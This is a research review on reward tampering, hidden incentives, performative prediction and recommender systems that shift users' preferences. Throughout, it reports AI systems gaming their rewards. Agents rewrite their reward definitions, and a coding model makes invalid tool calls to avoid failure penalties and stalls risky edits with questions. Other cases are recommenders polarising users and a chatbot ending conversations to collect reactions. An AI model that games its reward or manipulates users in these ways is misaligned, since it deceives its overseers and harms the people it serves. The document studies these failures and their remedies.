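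This requires a *likelihood function*, which specifies how probable each piece of feedback is, given the user's true settings and the current state. The designers have to supply this function because the agent never observes the true settings and so cannot learn it from its own data. They would need to describe how people respond when an agent flatters, misleads or pressures them. If they mistakenly give the fool the same credibility as the expert, the agent may ask both and average the answers. If the function is wrong, an agent can become confident in the wrong goal and stop benefiting from correction.

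Even with the right likelihood function, the agent benefits from knowing more about its user, which may give it an incentive to extract information. It might question or test people in ways they would object to, before it learns that they object.

The *counterfactual reward function* avoids part of the specification problem. The designers choose a policy they know to be safe, and the agent predicts what feedback it would have received under that policy. A reward model then turns the predicted feedback into a reward function, which the agent uses to score its real plans. In the grid, the safe policy stays in the left half, where the agent can meet the expert but not the fool. Once the agent has explored enough to know what the expert says, it scores every plan by the expert's answer, which visiting the fool cannot change.

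The reward model can use this feedback without correcting for tampering, because a safe policy does not tamper with it. The agent still needs a causal model good enough to work out what feedback the safe policy would have collected, and experiments alone cannot always answer such hypothetical questions. It also needs a safe policy that would have collected useful feedback.

### Learning that the agent can steer

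Armstrong, Leike and colleagues studied the same problem with a more abstract model in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). Their main example is a child who chooses a career by asking one parent, whose answer settles the question. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, because the agent can push the expected result in a chosen direction. If each parent's answer is instead an independent coin flip, the two careers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the process is *unriggable*. The child can still influence it, because when the parents disagree, the result depends on which of them the child asks. If the parents always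 agree, the process is *uninfluenceable*, because the environment has fixed the right career in advance and the child can only discover it.

An agent with a riggable process may accept a sure loss to get an easier goal. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward function, the child still asks her, because becoming a banker then gives a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father and becoming a doctor gives 1. Yet under either reward function taken alone, asking the father would have been better.

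Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. In one setting, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent was given this information. It avoided asking, because without an answer its reward was an even mixture of the two reward functions. It went straight to the money and scored 4.9 on the mixed reward but −0.1 on the correct one. Another agent, whose reward was set by the answer it would have received under a fixed default policy, went to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

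Unriggable processes can fail too. Suppose a coin flip decides both which side a chess program plays and whether it gets its reward when white wins or when black wins. If the program can reverse the reward but not the side, each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is still unriggable. But the program will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

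The direct and counterfactual methods of Everitt and colleagues are both uninfluenceable by this definition. In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong translated one framework into the other and found that the causal graphs look much the same for uninfluenceable processes. The 2020 paper acknowledges more openly that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers must define a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. People may therefore find it hard to correct an agent that cannot steer its own learning.

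### Rewards based on history and belief

None of these methods stops an agent from filling its view with fake diamonds, because they change the reward function but not its input. One remedy is to give the function the agent's whole history of actions and observations instead of only the latest view. A *history-based* function can exclude diamonds that appeared just after the agent visited the tile that makes fakes. But somebody has to write or train a function that detects every such trick.

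A *belief-based* function instead scores what the agent believes about the world, an approach that Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard. An agent that has covered its camera with pictures of diamonds still has to find its way around, so it keeps track of where the real diamonds are. If the reward depends on that estimate, the pictures earn nothing. The agent's view now affects the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent benefits from a clear view.

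Everitt and colleagues argue that the agent has no incentive to deceive itself about the diamonds, because it chooses actions using its *present* beliefs about the future. If those beliefs are accurate, it predicts that self-deception will put no diamonds in the goal area, so it gives that plan a low score. The designers must keep the beliefs it will hold later out of the score, or the incentive returns.

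The argument also depends on what the modeller counts as part of the agent. If only the part that chooses actions counts, the agent may find plans that the world model wrongly rates highly. Everitt and colleagues consider this less dangerous, because an agent that exploits errors in its own model usually fails at everything else too.

In practice, the right belief is hard to locate in a neural network. The network has no labelled entry for "real diamonds", and its internal representation may change as it learns. The function has to reward beliefs about diamonds rather than beliefs about pictures of diamonds, but the network may not separate the two.

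### From diagrams to working agents

These claims rest on diagrams and assume that agents plan well, so they needed testing on agents that learn. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter used a grid with more rocks than diamonds, where the agent could push around the words that defined its reward. A standard agent soon changed the words and collected rocks. The current-function agent learned separate estimates for rocks and diamonds, and maximised whichever one the current words specified. It left the words alone and did much better at collecting diamonds, though it observed less reward. The researchers had told it which part of the world was the reward function, which a real system might have to work out for itself.

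*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) develops a more general method. When an experience brings a reward that the agent's reward model did not predict, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains only one of them on that experience. It then scores both copies' behaviour with the agent's current reward model and value estimates. The agent learns from the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as high as the other.

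In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner finds the switch and then pursues rocks. With the new method, the copy that learns from the switched rewards starts to favour rocks. The current estimates give that copy a lower score, so the agent discards the experience. Across four grids and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the intended reward.

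The method depends heavily on first training the agent where hacking is impossible. Opryshko and colleagues did this with the grid agents, and in the test where they skipped it, the method did no better than an ordinary learner. They also tried freezing the reward model after the initial training instead of checking later experiences. This matched training on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks, so the check made a difference in only two. In one of those two, a grid where the frozen model contained errors, performance collapsed without the check.

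In the tomato-watering grid, a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. A belief-based reward prevented hacking only after the researchers supplied a model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes. The agent did not learn by itself to tell watered tomatoes from tiles that only looked like them.

Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good reward. They cite a textbook example in which an elevator rewarded for short waiting times picks people up quickly but never drops them off. Including travel time in the reward fixes this, but the elevator then neglects the upper floors at busy times. An agent that scored its plans with the current reward function would behave the same way without tampering with the function. Opryshko and colleagues report the same limit for their method. If the reward model already rewards the wrong behaviour, experiences that encourage that behaviour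 will pass the method's check.

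## When does a learning system act on an incentive its designers thought was hidden?

Designers can remove an incentive by changing what an agent maximises, as Everitt and colleagues proposed, but in practice they often rely on the training method to keep the agent from learning to act on it. A recommender that learns only from whether each prediction was right cannot learn that changing its users would make later predictions easier. This protection can fail. When Krueger and colleagues added a standard tuning procedure to simple learners, some began to give up immediate performance in ways that improved their future data, although the objective had stayed the same.

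### Present, revealed and pursued

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. If a crash-prediction system's warnings make drivers brake, fewer of the crashes it predicts happen, which changes its data. Winter road conditions also change the data of a system trained in summer, but that shift is not auto-induced.

The designers wanted the braking, so such a shift need not be harmful. Krueger and colleagues give a harmful example from medicine. A model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for asthmatic patients because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If doctors relied on that prediction and treated asthmatic patients less aggressively, more of these patients would become seriously ill. The model has no incentive to cause this harm. The harder problem arises when a system learns to cause a shift because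 the shift improves its score.

The paper calls an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance, and *absent* otherwise. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way, and *eschews* it if it doesn't.

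A recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict. Training on one prediction at a time hides this incentive, but comparing recommenders over a longer period may reveal it. Even then, the recommender may not act on it if working out which articles drive people away is too hard or there are easier ways to gain accuracy.

A causal influence diagram does not show whether an incentive is hidden or revealed. Two recommenders with the same objective and readers can have the same diagram, even if one is trained by a method that reveals an incentive and the other by a method that hides it. Good behaviour does not prove that an incentive is hidden either, since the learner may have had too little training to find the opportunity. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that a learner should act on any incentive its training reveals.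 They call these *unit tests*, a programmers' term for small checks on single pieces of code.

### Two unit tests

In the first test, the system predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero. The second number has a variance of 1. The first normally has a variance of σ², but it is zero if the system predicted a value above 0.5 for the second number on the previous step. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for both.

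An honest system that always predicts zero has an expected loss of σ² + 1 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises the expected error on that number from 1 to about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, but removes the error on the first number at the next step. A system that does this at every step has an expected loss of about 1.25, so the manipulation lowers the expected loss whenever σ² is more than about 0.25. If σ² is 1, the loss falls from 2 to about 1.25.

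The second test is a reinforcement-learning problem based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which the agent plays each round against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent an extra 1/2 now, whatever it did last time, but cooperating adds 1 to its reward at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2. Cooperating is worthwhile if the discount factor γ exceeds 1/2. The designers set γ to zero to make the agent myopic, so it should defect.

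Cooperation counts as failure here because the agent gives up reward now to improve the environment it will meet later. A recommender does the same if it shows partisan articles to change its readers.

Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. In the first, the system adjusted its two predictions by gradient descent, the usual method of reducing error in small steps. In the second, the agent used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, with the discount factor γ set to zero.

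### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At a fixed interval of training steps, it copies the best-scoring fifth of the learners over the worst-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's training is the inner loop, and the copying is the outer loop. Engineers use the outer loop to find good settings, but it also copies what the learners have learned, so it can spread any behaviour that scores well.

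With this outer loop, learners often failed both tests, even though each learner's own training was still myopic. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. Shorter intervals between selections also led to more failures, because they gave the outer loop more chances to select.

One reason is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the inner loop. By the end of an interval of several steps, a learner's earlier actions have already affected its rewards. To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the sum of rewards over the interval. Agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

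Population-based training, however, also caused failures with an interval of a single step. The second reason is a correlation between past and present actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it is probably collecting the benefit of that earlier choice. If a policy cooperates with probability *c* at every step, its average reward is

$$c - \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - 1).$$

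The first *c* is the reward gained from having cooperated last time, and the ½*c* is the reward given up by cooperating now. The average rises with *c*, so selecting policies by their latest reward still favours cooperators.

The paper illustrates this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. At the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 because its environment now reflects its own defection, while the new copy earns 1/2. One step later, by the payoff table, both defectors earn −1/2, less than the cooperators' 0, so the outer loop starts replacing them with cooperators.

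Even without an outer loop, correlation between an agent's successive actions can mislead it. With γ at zero, Q-learning should learn the average immediate reward of each action. If the previous action were equally likely to be either one, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets −1/2 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. When the agent mostly cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 1/2 and make defecting look better. It then defects several times in a row, earns −1/2 for each repeat, and goes back to cooperating.

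Three of the first five Q-learning runs failed in this way, with the agent cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. In a larger set that included those five, 10 of 30 failed. These failures are weaker evidence than the population results, because Krueger and colleagues had to arrange the starting conditions. They gave each agent an artificial memory of a bad defection and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. But once the pattern began, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

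A causal diagram could represent both mechanisms, but only if the modeller treats the whole policy as the decision, because the policy affects the previous action, which affects the present reward. If the modeller draws the present action as the decision, no path runs from the decision to the previous action, and the diagram shows no incentive to influence it. Engineers who think of their system as choosing one action at a time would probably draw the second diagram.

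### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. It also trains many learners in parallel, but moves each one to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its environment, the benefit goes to the next learner placed there.

With swapping, a lone defector among cooperators in the second unit test earns 1/2 at every step, because it always arrives in an environment where the last agent cooperated. The learner that follows it earns −1. The outer loop therefore copies the defector, as intended. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests, and no Q-learning agent ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

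### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service to see what a revealed incentive might do in a recommender. The simulation had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each type of reader has a loyalty, which determines how often they visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on something according to their interests. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click.

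After each recommendation, the reader's interest in the top type of article always rises a little. This represents the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Loyalty changes in proportion to the reader's interest in that article, so readers who get what they like come back more often. A recommender will therefore change its readers even without an outer loop, and the experiment tests only whether population-based training makes the changes faster or larger.

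In 20 trials, each with 20 learners and an interval of ten steps, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner than ordinary training did. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up nearly the whole audience.

A recommender that learns faster might change its readers more for that reason alone, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two training methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training below 60 percent accuracy and more drift above it, which suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders could exploit the incentive. But an audience of one type is easier to predict, so the comparison cannot separate accuracy gained by predicting better from accuracy gained by changing the audience.

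The results were similar for other settings as long as the audience started out evenly mixed and loyalty changed faster than interests. Studies of actual recommenders are needed to find out whether real readers change in these ways. Farquhar and colleagues later used the same simulation to test another remedy.

In this simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift under population-based training, and it slowed learning under ordinary training. The method depends on the environments being interchangeable. All 20 copies of the service began with the same readers, but the recommenders changed the readers in each copy in different ways, so a good recommendation in one copy could be a bad one in another.

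### Performative prediction

Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had presented an early version of this work at a 2019 workshop, in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. Soon afterwards, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general mathematical account of predictions that change what they predict, in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it produces:

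$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

Here *Z* is a data point and ℓ is the loss. In a survey of the field, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) split this risk into two parts. If φ is the model now in use, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

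A new model can do well by *learning*, which means predicting current data accurately, or by *steering*, which means changing the data so that it is easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues had earlier described the same two ways for a recommender to improve its score.

A coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, but publishing a forecast pushes the coin towards it, so that a forecast of ½ + θ changes the chance of heads to 0.7 + 0.2θ. (The full example includes a second kind of coin, with heads and tails reversed.) Someone who keeps updating the forecast to match the latest results will forecast 70 percent, then 74, then 74.8, and will settle at 75 percent. That forecast is accurate, because the coin then lands heads 75 percent of the time. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*,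 because retraining it on the data it produces would not change it.

But a different forecast has a lower average squared error. With a forecast of about 83 percent, the coin lands heads about 77 percent of the time. The forecast is too high, but its average squared error is 0.183 instead of 0.188 because the coin has become more predictable. The *performatively optimal* model gives a less accurate forecast that makes the coin easier to predict, as does a learner that fails the first unit test.

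Ordinary retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so it responds only to learning and the incentive to steer stays hidden. Deploying several models and keeping the one with the best results also gives credit for steering. Population-based training works this way, which helps explain why it revealed incentives that the inner loop had hidden.

A stable model may still have changed people. In the example, retraining moved the coin from 70 to 75 percent heads without any attempt to steer it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data a stable model receives never contradict it. Accurate predictions don't rule out this kind of influence either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find predictors that shape outcomes even though no efficient test can distinguish their predictions from the true outcomes.

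The basic framework also has no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same data. In the simulated news service, however, readers keep their changed interests, so the effect of a recommendation depends on everything they saw before. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) makes this contrast and models how preferences build up.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) is more recent and more reassuring about retraining. It considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the most prominent positions to the videos with the highest predictions. Suppose watch time depends 10 percent on the video's quality and 90 percent on the prediction itself. Each round of retraining then closes a tenth of the gap between prediction and quality, so about 90 percent of the original error is gone after 22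 rounds. Hardt proves that, with a large enough penalty on high predictions, retraining leads to a ranking by quality even if the model's influence is many times stronger.

This ranking result assumes that the model influences all videos equally. Suppose one video would hold viewers for six minutes whatever the model predicts, and another for five minutes plus half the model's prediction. Retraining settles on six minutes for the first and ten for the second, which reverses their order. Hardt's formulas allow for such cases, but the ranking guarantee no longer holds. The result also assumes that each video has a quality the model cannot change, so it doesn't cover lasting changes in what viewers like.

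### Shift in language-model training and use

Language models write some of the text that later models train on, so they too can shift their own training data. Hardt analyses an idealised case where each new model trains on a mixture of human text and the previous model's output. The model's distance from human text halves each round if half of the mixture is human, and stays the same if none of it is. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that when models repeatedly train on generated text, their political lean can strengthen, weaken or reverse, depending on the human data in the mixture. These shifts occur because each model learns to match its training text, and no outer loop selects models for making later text easier to predict.

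A chatbot might also change what its users write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analysed about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. They checked whether the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages changed when the service switched to a new model version. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three switches they could study. Results for individual heavy users were weaker, as all six measures fell but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain what caused the drops.

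Users' messages change for other reasons too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that what people ask a deployed model changes considerably over time, and treats this as natural drift. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models shift that comes partly from the learner and partly from outside. Qiu and colleagues would need to separate these two sources to establish that chatbots reduced the variety of users' ideas. Even that would not show that training had rewarded the models for doing so.

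Developers sometimes run an outer loop by hand, testing several versions of a chatbot on live users and keeping the one with the best results. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) describe a system of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a chatbot to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which they chose partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most strongly trained version earned 28 percent more hearts than the baseline.

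That version also said "bye" in 2.8 percent of its responses, against 0.72 percent for the baseline, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to receive a heart, because people often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The chatbot had learned to end conversations, which seems unlikely to bring users back. This suggests that it was exploiting the immediate reward, and that any incentive to increase long-term use remained hidden or was too weak to affect its behavior.

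The programming company Cursor reports a case in which a model did change its own training data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes retraining the company's coding model, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file, and the team originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Like a recommender that drives away unpredictable users, it raised its score by removing the tasks it was likely to do badly on. This required no outer loop, because an invalid call avoided a penalty on the current task. The team fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

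Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Its editing rate fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

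## Do recommender systems shift their users' preferences to score better?

The charge that recommender systems manipulate their users combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that recommendations change what people want or believe. The second is that a system trained for engagement learns to cause those changes because they raise its score. Field experiments on X support the first claim, although the effects are small and several large studies on other platforms found none. The evidence for the second comes from simulations whose designers built the users so that changing them would raise the score.

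### Forecasting a recommender's influence

Carroll and colleagues use a platform's records of what users saw and chose to forecast a new recommender's influence before it is deployed. The records don't include users' preferences, so the method has to infer them from the choices.

It represents preferences and items as vectors, and a user's engagement with an item is higher the more closely the two point in the same direction. At each step the recommender shows a *slate* (a selection of items), and the user picks one. Carroll and colleagues assume that they know the *choice model*, the formula that turns preferences into choices:

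$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P(s = x)\, e^{\beta x^\top u}.$$

Here *u* is the user's current preferences, *x* is an item, and *P(s = x)* is the item's share of the slate. The number β measures how consistently the user picks what suits them. If β is zero, the user picks from the slate at random.

A neural network then learns from past interactions. It takes a user's history of slates and choices and outputs probabilities for the user's next preferences, which the choice model uses to predict what the user will pick from the next slate. Training compares that prediction with the actual pick. The training data doesn't include users' preferences, but the network has to learn how preferences respond to slates to predict choices well.

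To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it choose a slate, have the network simulate the user's choice, add both to the history, and repeat. They average many such runs to get the forecast. Existing users have already been exposed to earlier recommenders, so another version of the method first estimates what a user preferred at the start and then simulates a different history from that point.

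The weak point is the choice model, because different preferences can explain the same clicks. In the experiments, a moderately wrong choice model did little harm. A worse one did more harm, but it also predicted choices less accurately, which a platform could check.

### What long-horizon training gained

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. Preferences were represented as directions on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users expected future slates to resemble the current one, so at each step their preferences tended to shift towards ones that such slates would satisfy more easily.

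The researchers also made β depend on the user's position on the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. Users near 270 degrees chose more consistently and so produced more engagement. With random recommendations, users mostly drifted towards 80 degrees, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting them towards 270 degrees instead.

One recommender trained for long-term engagement and another, myopic one for immediate engagement. Penalised versions of both had two further terms in their objective. These terms scored the chosen items by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, which the paper calls *natural preference shifts*. The cumulative scores, averaged over 1,000 runs, were:

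| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised long-horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one, but its users ended up choosing items that had almost no value under their initial preferences and negative value under their natural ones. The myopic recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less, so some of the shift occurred without any reward for causing it.

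The penalty kept users' preferences much closer to what they would have been without the recommender's influence. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was large enough for a company to notice. The penalised long-horizon recommender got 30 percent less engagement than the unpenalised one, and less than even the myopic one.

These figures come from training and scoring with the true simulated users, which no platform could do. When the researchers trained recommenders on the learned user model instead, the penalised one still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the manipulative recommender. The learned model ranked the two correctly but overestimated the manipulative one's total at 7.17. A platform could use such a model to compare recommenders, but it might badly underestimate the harm the worse one does.

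Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the setup so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiment therefore shows that their method can detect and reduce manipulation when manipulating users improves the system's score. It does not estimate how often manipulating real people would improve the score.

### Polarising users to collect clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a simpler recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They trained it with Q-learning on five types of user. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rises, up to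 a limit of 75 percent.

The recommender learned a strategy with roughly three phases. In the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them mainly left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this polarising tactic on centrists, because the tactic did not work on them. The same pattern appeared with types of user that were absent from training.

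Kasirzadeh and Evans also give a test for this kind of exploitation. A recommender exploits user tampering if the same training process would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. In that world, showing right-wing articles to someone already known to be left-wing would lose clicks without making later clicks more likely.

The polarising strategy got rewards similar to those of a crude baseline, which recommended ten articles at random and then stayed with the source that had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy, although a less manipulative one did about as well. But the baseline also benefits from polarisation by accident, since about a third of its random articles come from the opposing side. So it doesn't show how much reward a recommender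 could get without polarising anyone.

Some research on social media users supports the assumption that opposing articles polarise people, but the evidence is mixed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became slightly less polarised. If that result is typical, the simulated strategy would have the opposite effect on real users.

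Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as interference with the environment, because the rule that counts clicks never changes. Two possible remedies, direct learning and counterfactual reward functions, depend on the assumption that the hidden quantity the agent is trying to learn does not affect what happens next in its environment. But a user's interests affect their next click, and a recommender that recorded no clicks could learn nothing about its users. The remaining remedy is to reward predicted clicks, but engineers would have to update the predictor when people's interests change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, without rewarding the changes that the recommender caused.

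### Large shifts from simple strategies

A recommender can transform its users' tastes without learning anything about how to change them. Dean and Morgenstern build in *biased assimilation*, the tendency to move towards things one already likes and away from things one dislikes. If *p* is the user's preference vector and *q* is the recommended item, both of length one, then the new preferences are

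$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q)\,q,$$

rescaled to length one. The number η is the user's sensitivity to recommendations, and $p_t^\top q$ is how much the user likes the item, from −1 to 1.

Suppose the recommender shows the same item at every step. As long as the user likes it at all to begin with, they come to like it almost perfectly:

$$(p_t^\top q)^{-2} - 1 = (1+\eta)^{-2t}\left[(p_0^\top q)^{-2} - 1\right].$$

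With a sensitivity of 0.1, for example, a user whose liking for an item starts at 0.5 reaches 0.83 after ten recommendations of it and 0.97 after twenty. To score well, the recommender only has to find an item the user mildly likes and keep recommending it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that its total shortfall against a perfect score then stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If many users with similar tastes receive the same item, the differences between their tastes disappear, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*.

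This model doesn't account for boredom. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire of very similar content, which would make endless repetition a poor strategy with real users.

They propose mixing items at random. If a user's taste lies midway between two fairly similar items, showing only one of them shifts the user's taste towards it, while choosing between them at random makes the shifts cancel out on average. The user's preferences then stay close to where they began, provided that the user becomes less sensitive to recommendations over time and the platform has a varied enough range of items.

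Ranking items by popularity can have a similar effect. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) models rankings that update as users engage with items, and tests the model in simulations and in interactive experiments with hundreds of people. This feedback loop can amplify extreme content even if the ranking rule doesn't predict how users will change.

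### What X's feed does to its users

The best evidence that a commercial algorithm changes attitudes comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. They paid participants to use the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

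Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, participants became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Party identification and *affective polarisation* (hostility towards the other party's supporters) did not change detectably.

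Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. But people had originally chosen their own feed settings, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

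A second experiment on X altered the feed's contents directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people during the American election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension began a seven-day period in which it moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

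People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did. People who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 percent confidence intervals that run from nearly zero to more than four degrees. While people were using the feed, anger fell by about five points out of 100 among those who saw fewer of the posts and rose by about as much among those who saw more, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards. The participants had unusually political feeds, and one commentator quoted by the Science Media Centre cautioned against generalising from the most heated phase of an election.

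Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last. They randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, over six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives promoted constructive posts, news, or political content likely to appeal to both parties. Together they reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues equate this to about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States.

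The effect is real but very small, and only two of the five rankings had a statistically significant effect individually. The study found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones, which may have diluted the effect.

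### The null results

Other large experiments found no effect on attitudes. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but did not detectably change their polarisation or political attitudes. Stray and colleagues list similar null results for removing reshared posts and for showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. One possible explanation, based on Gauthier's results, is that switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects.

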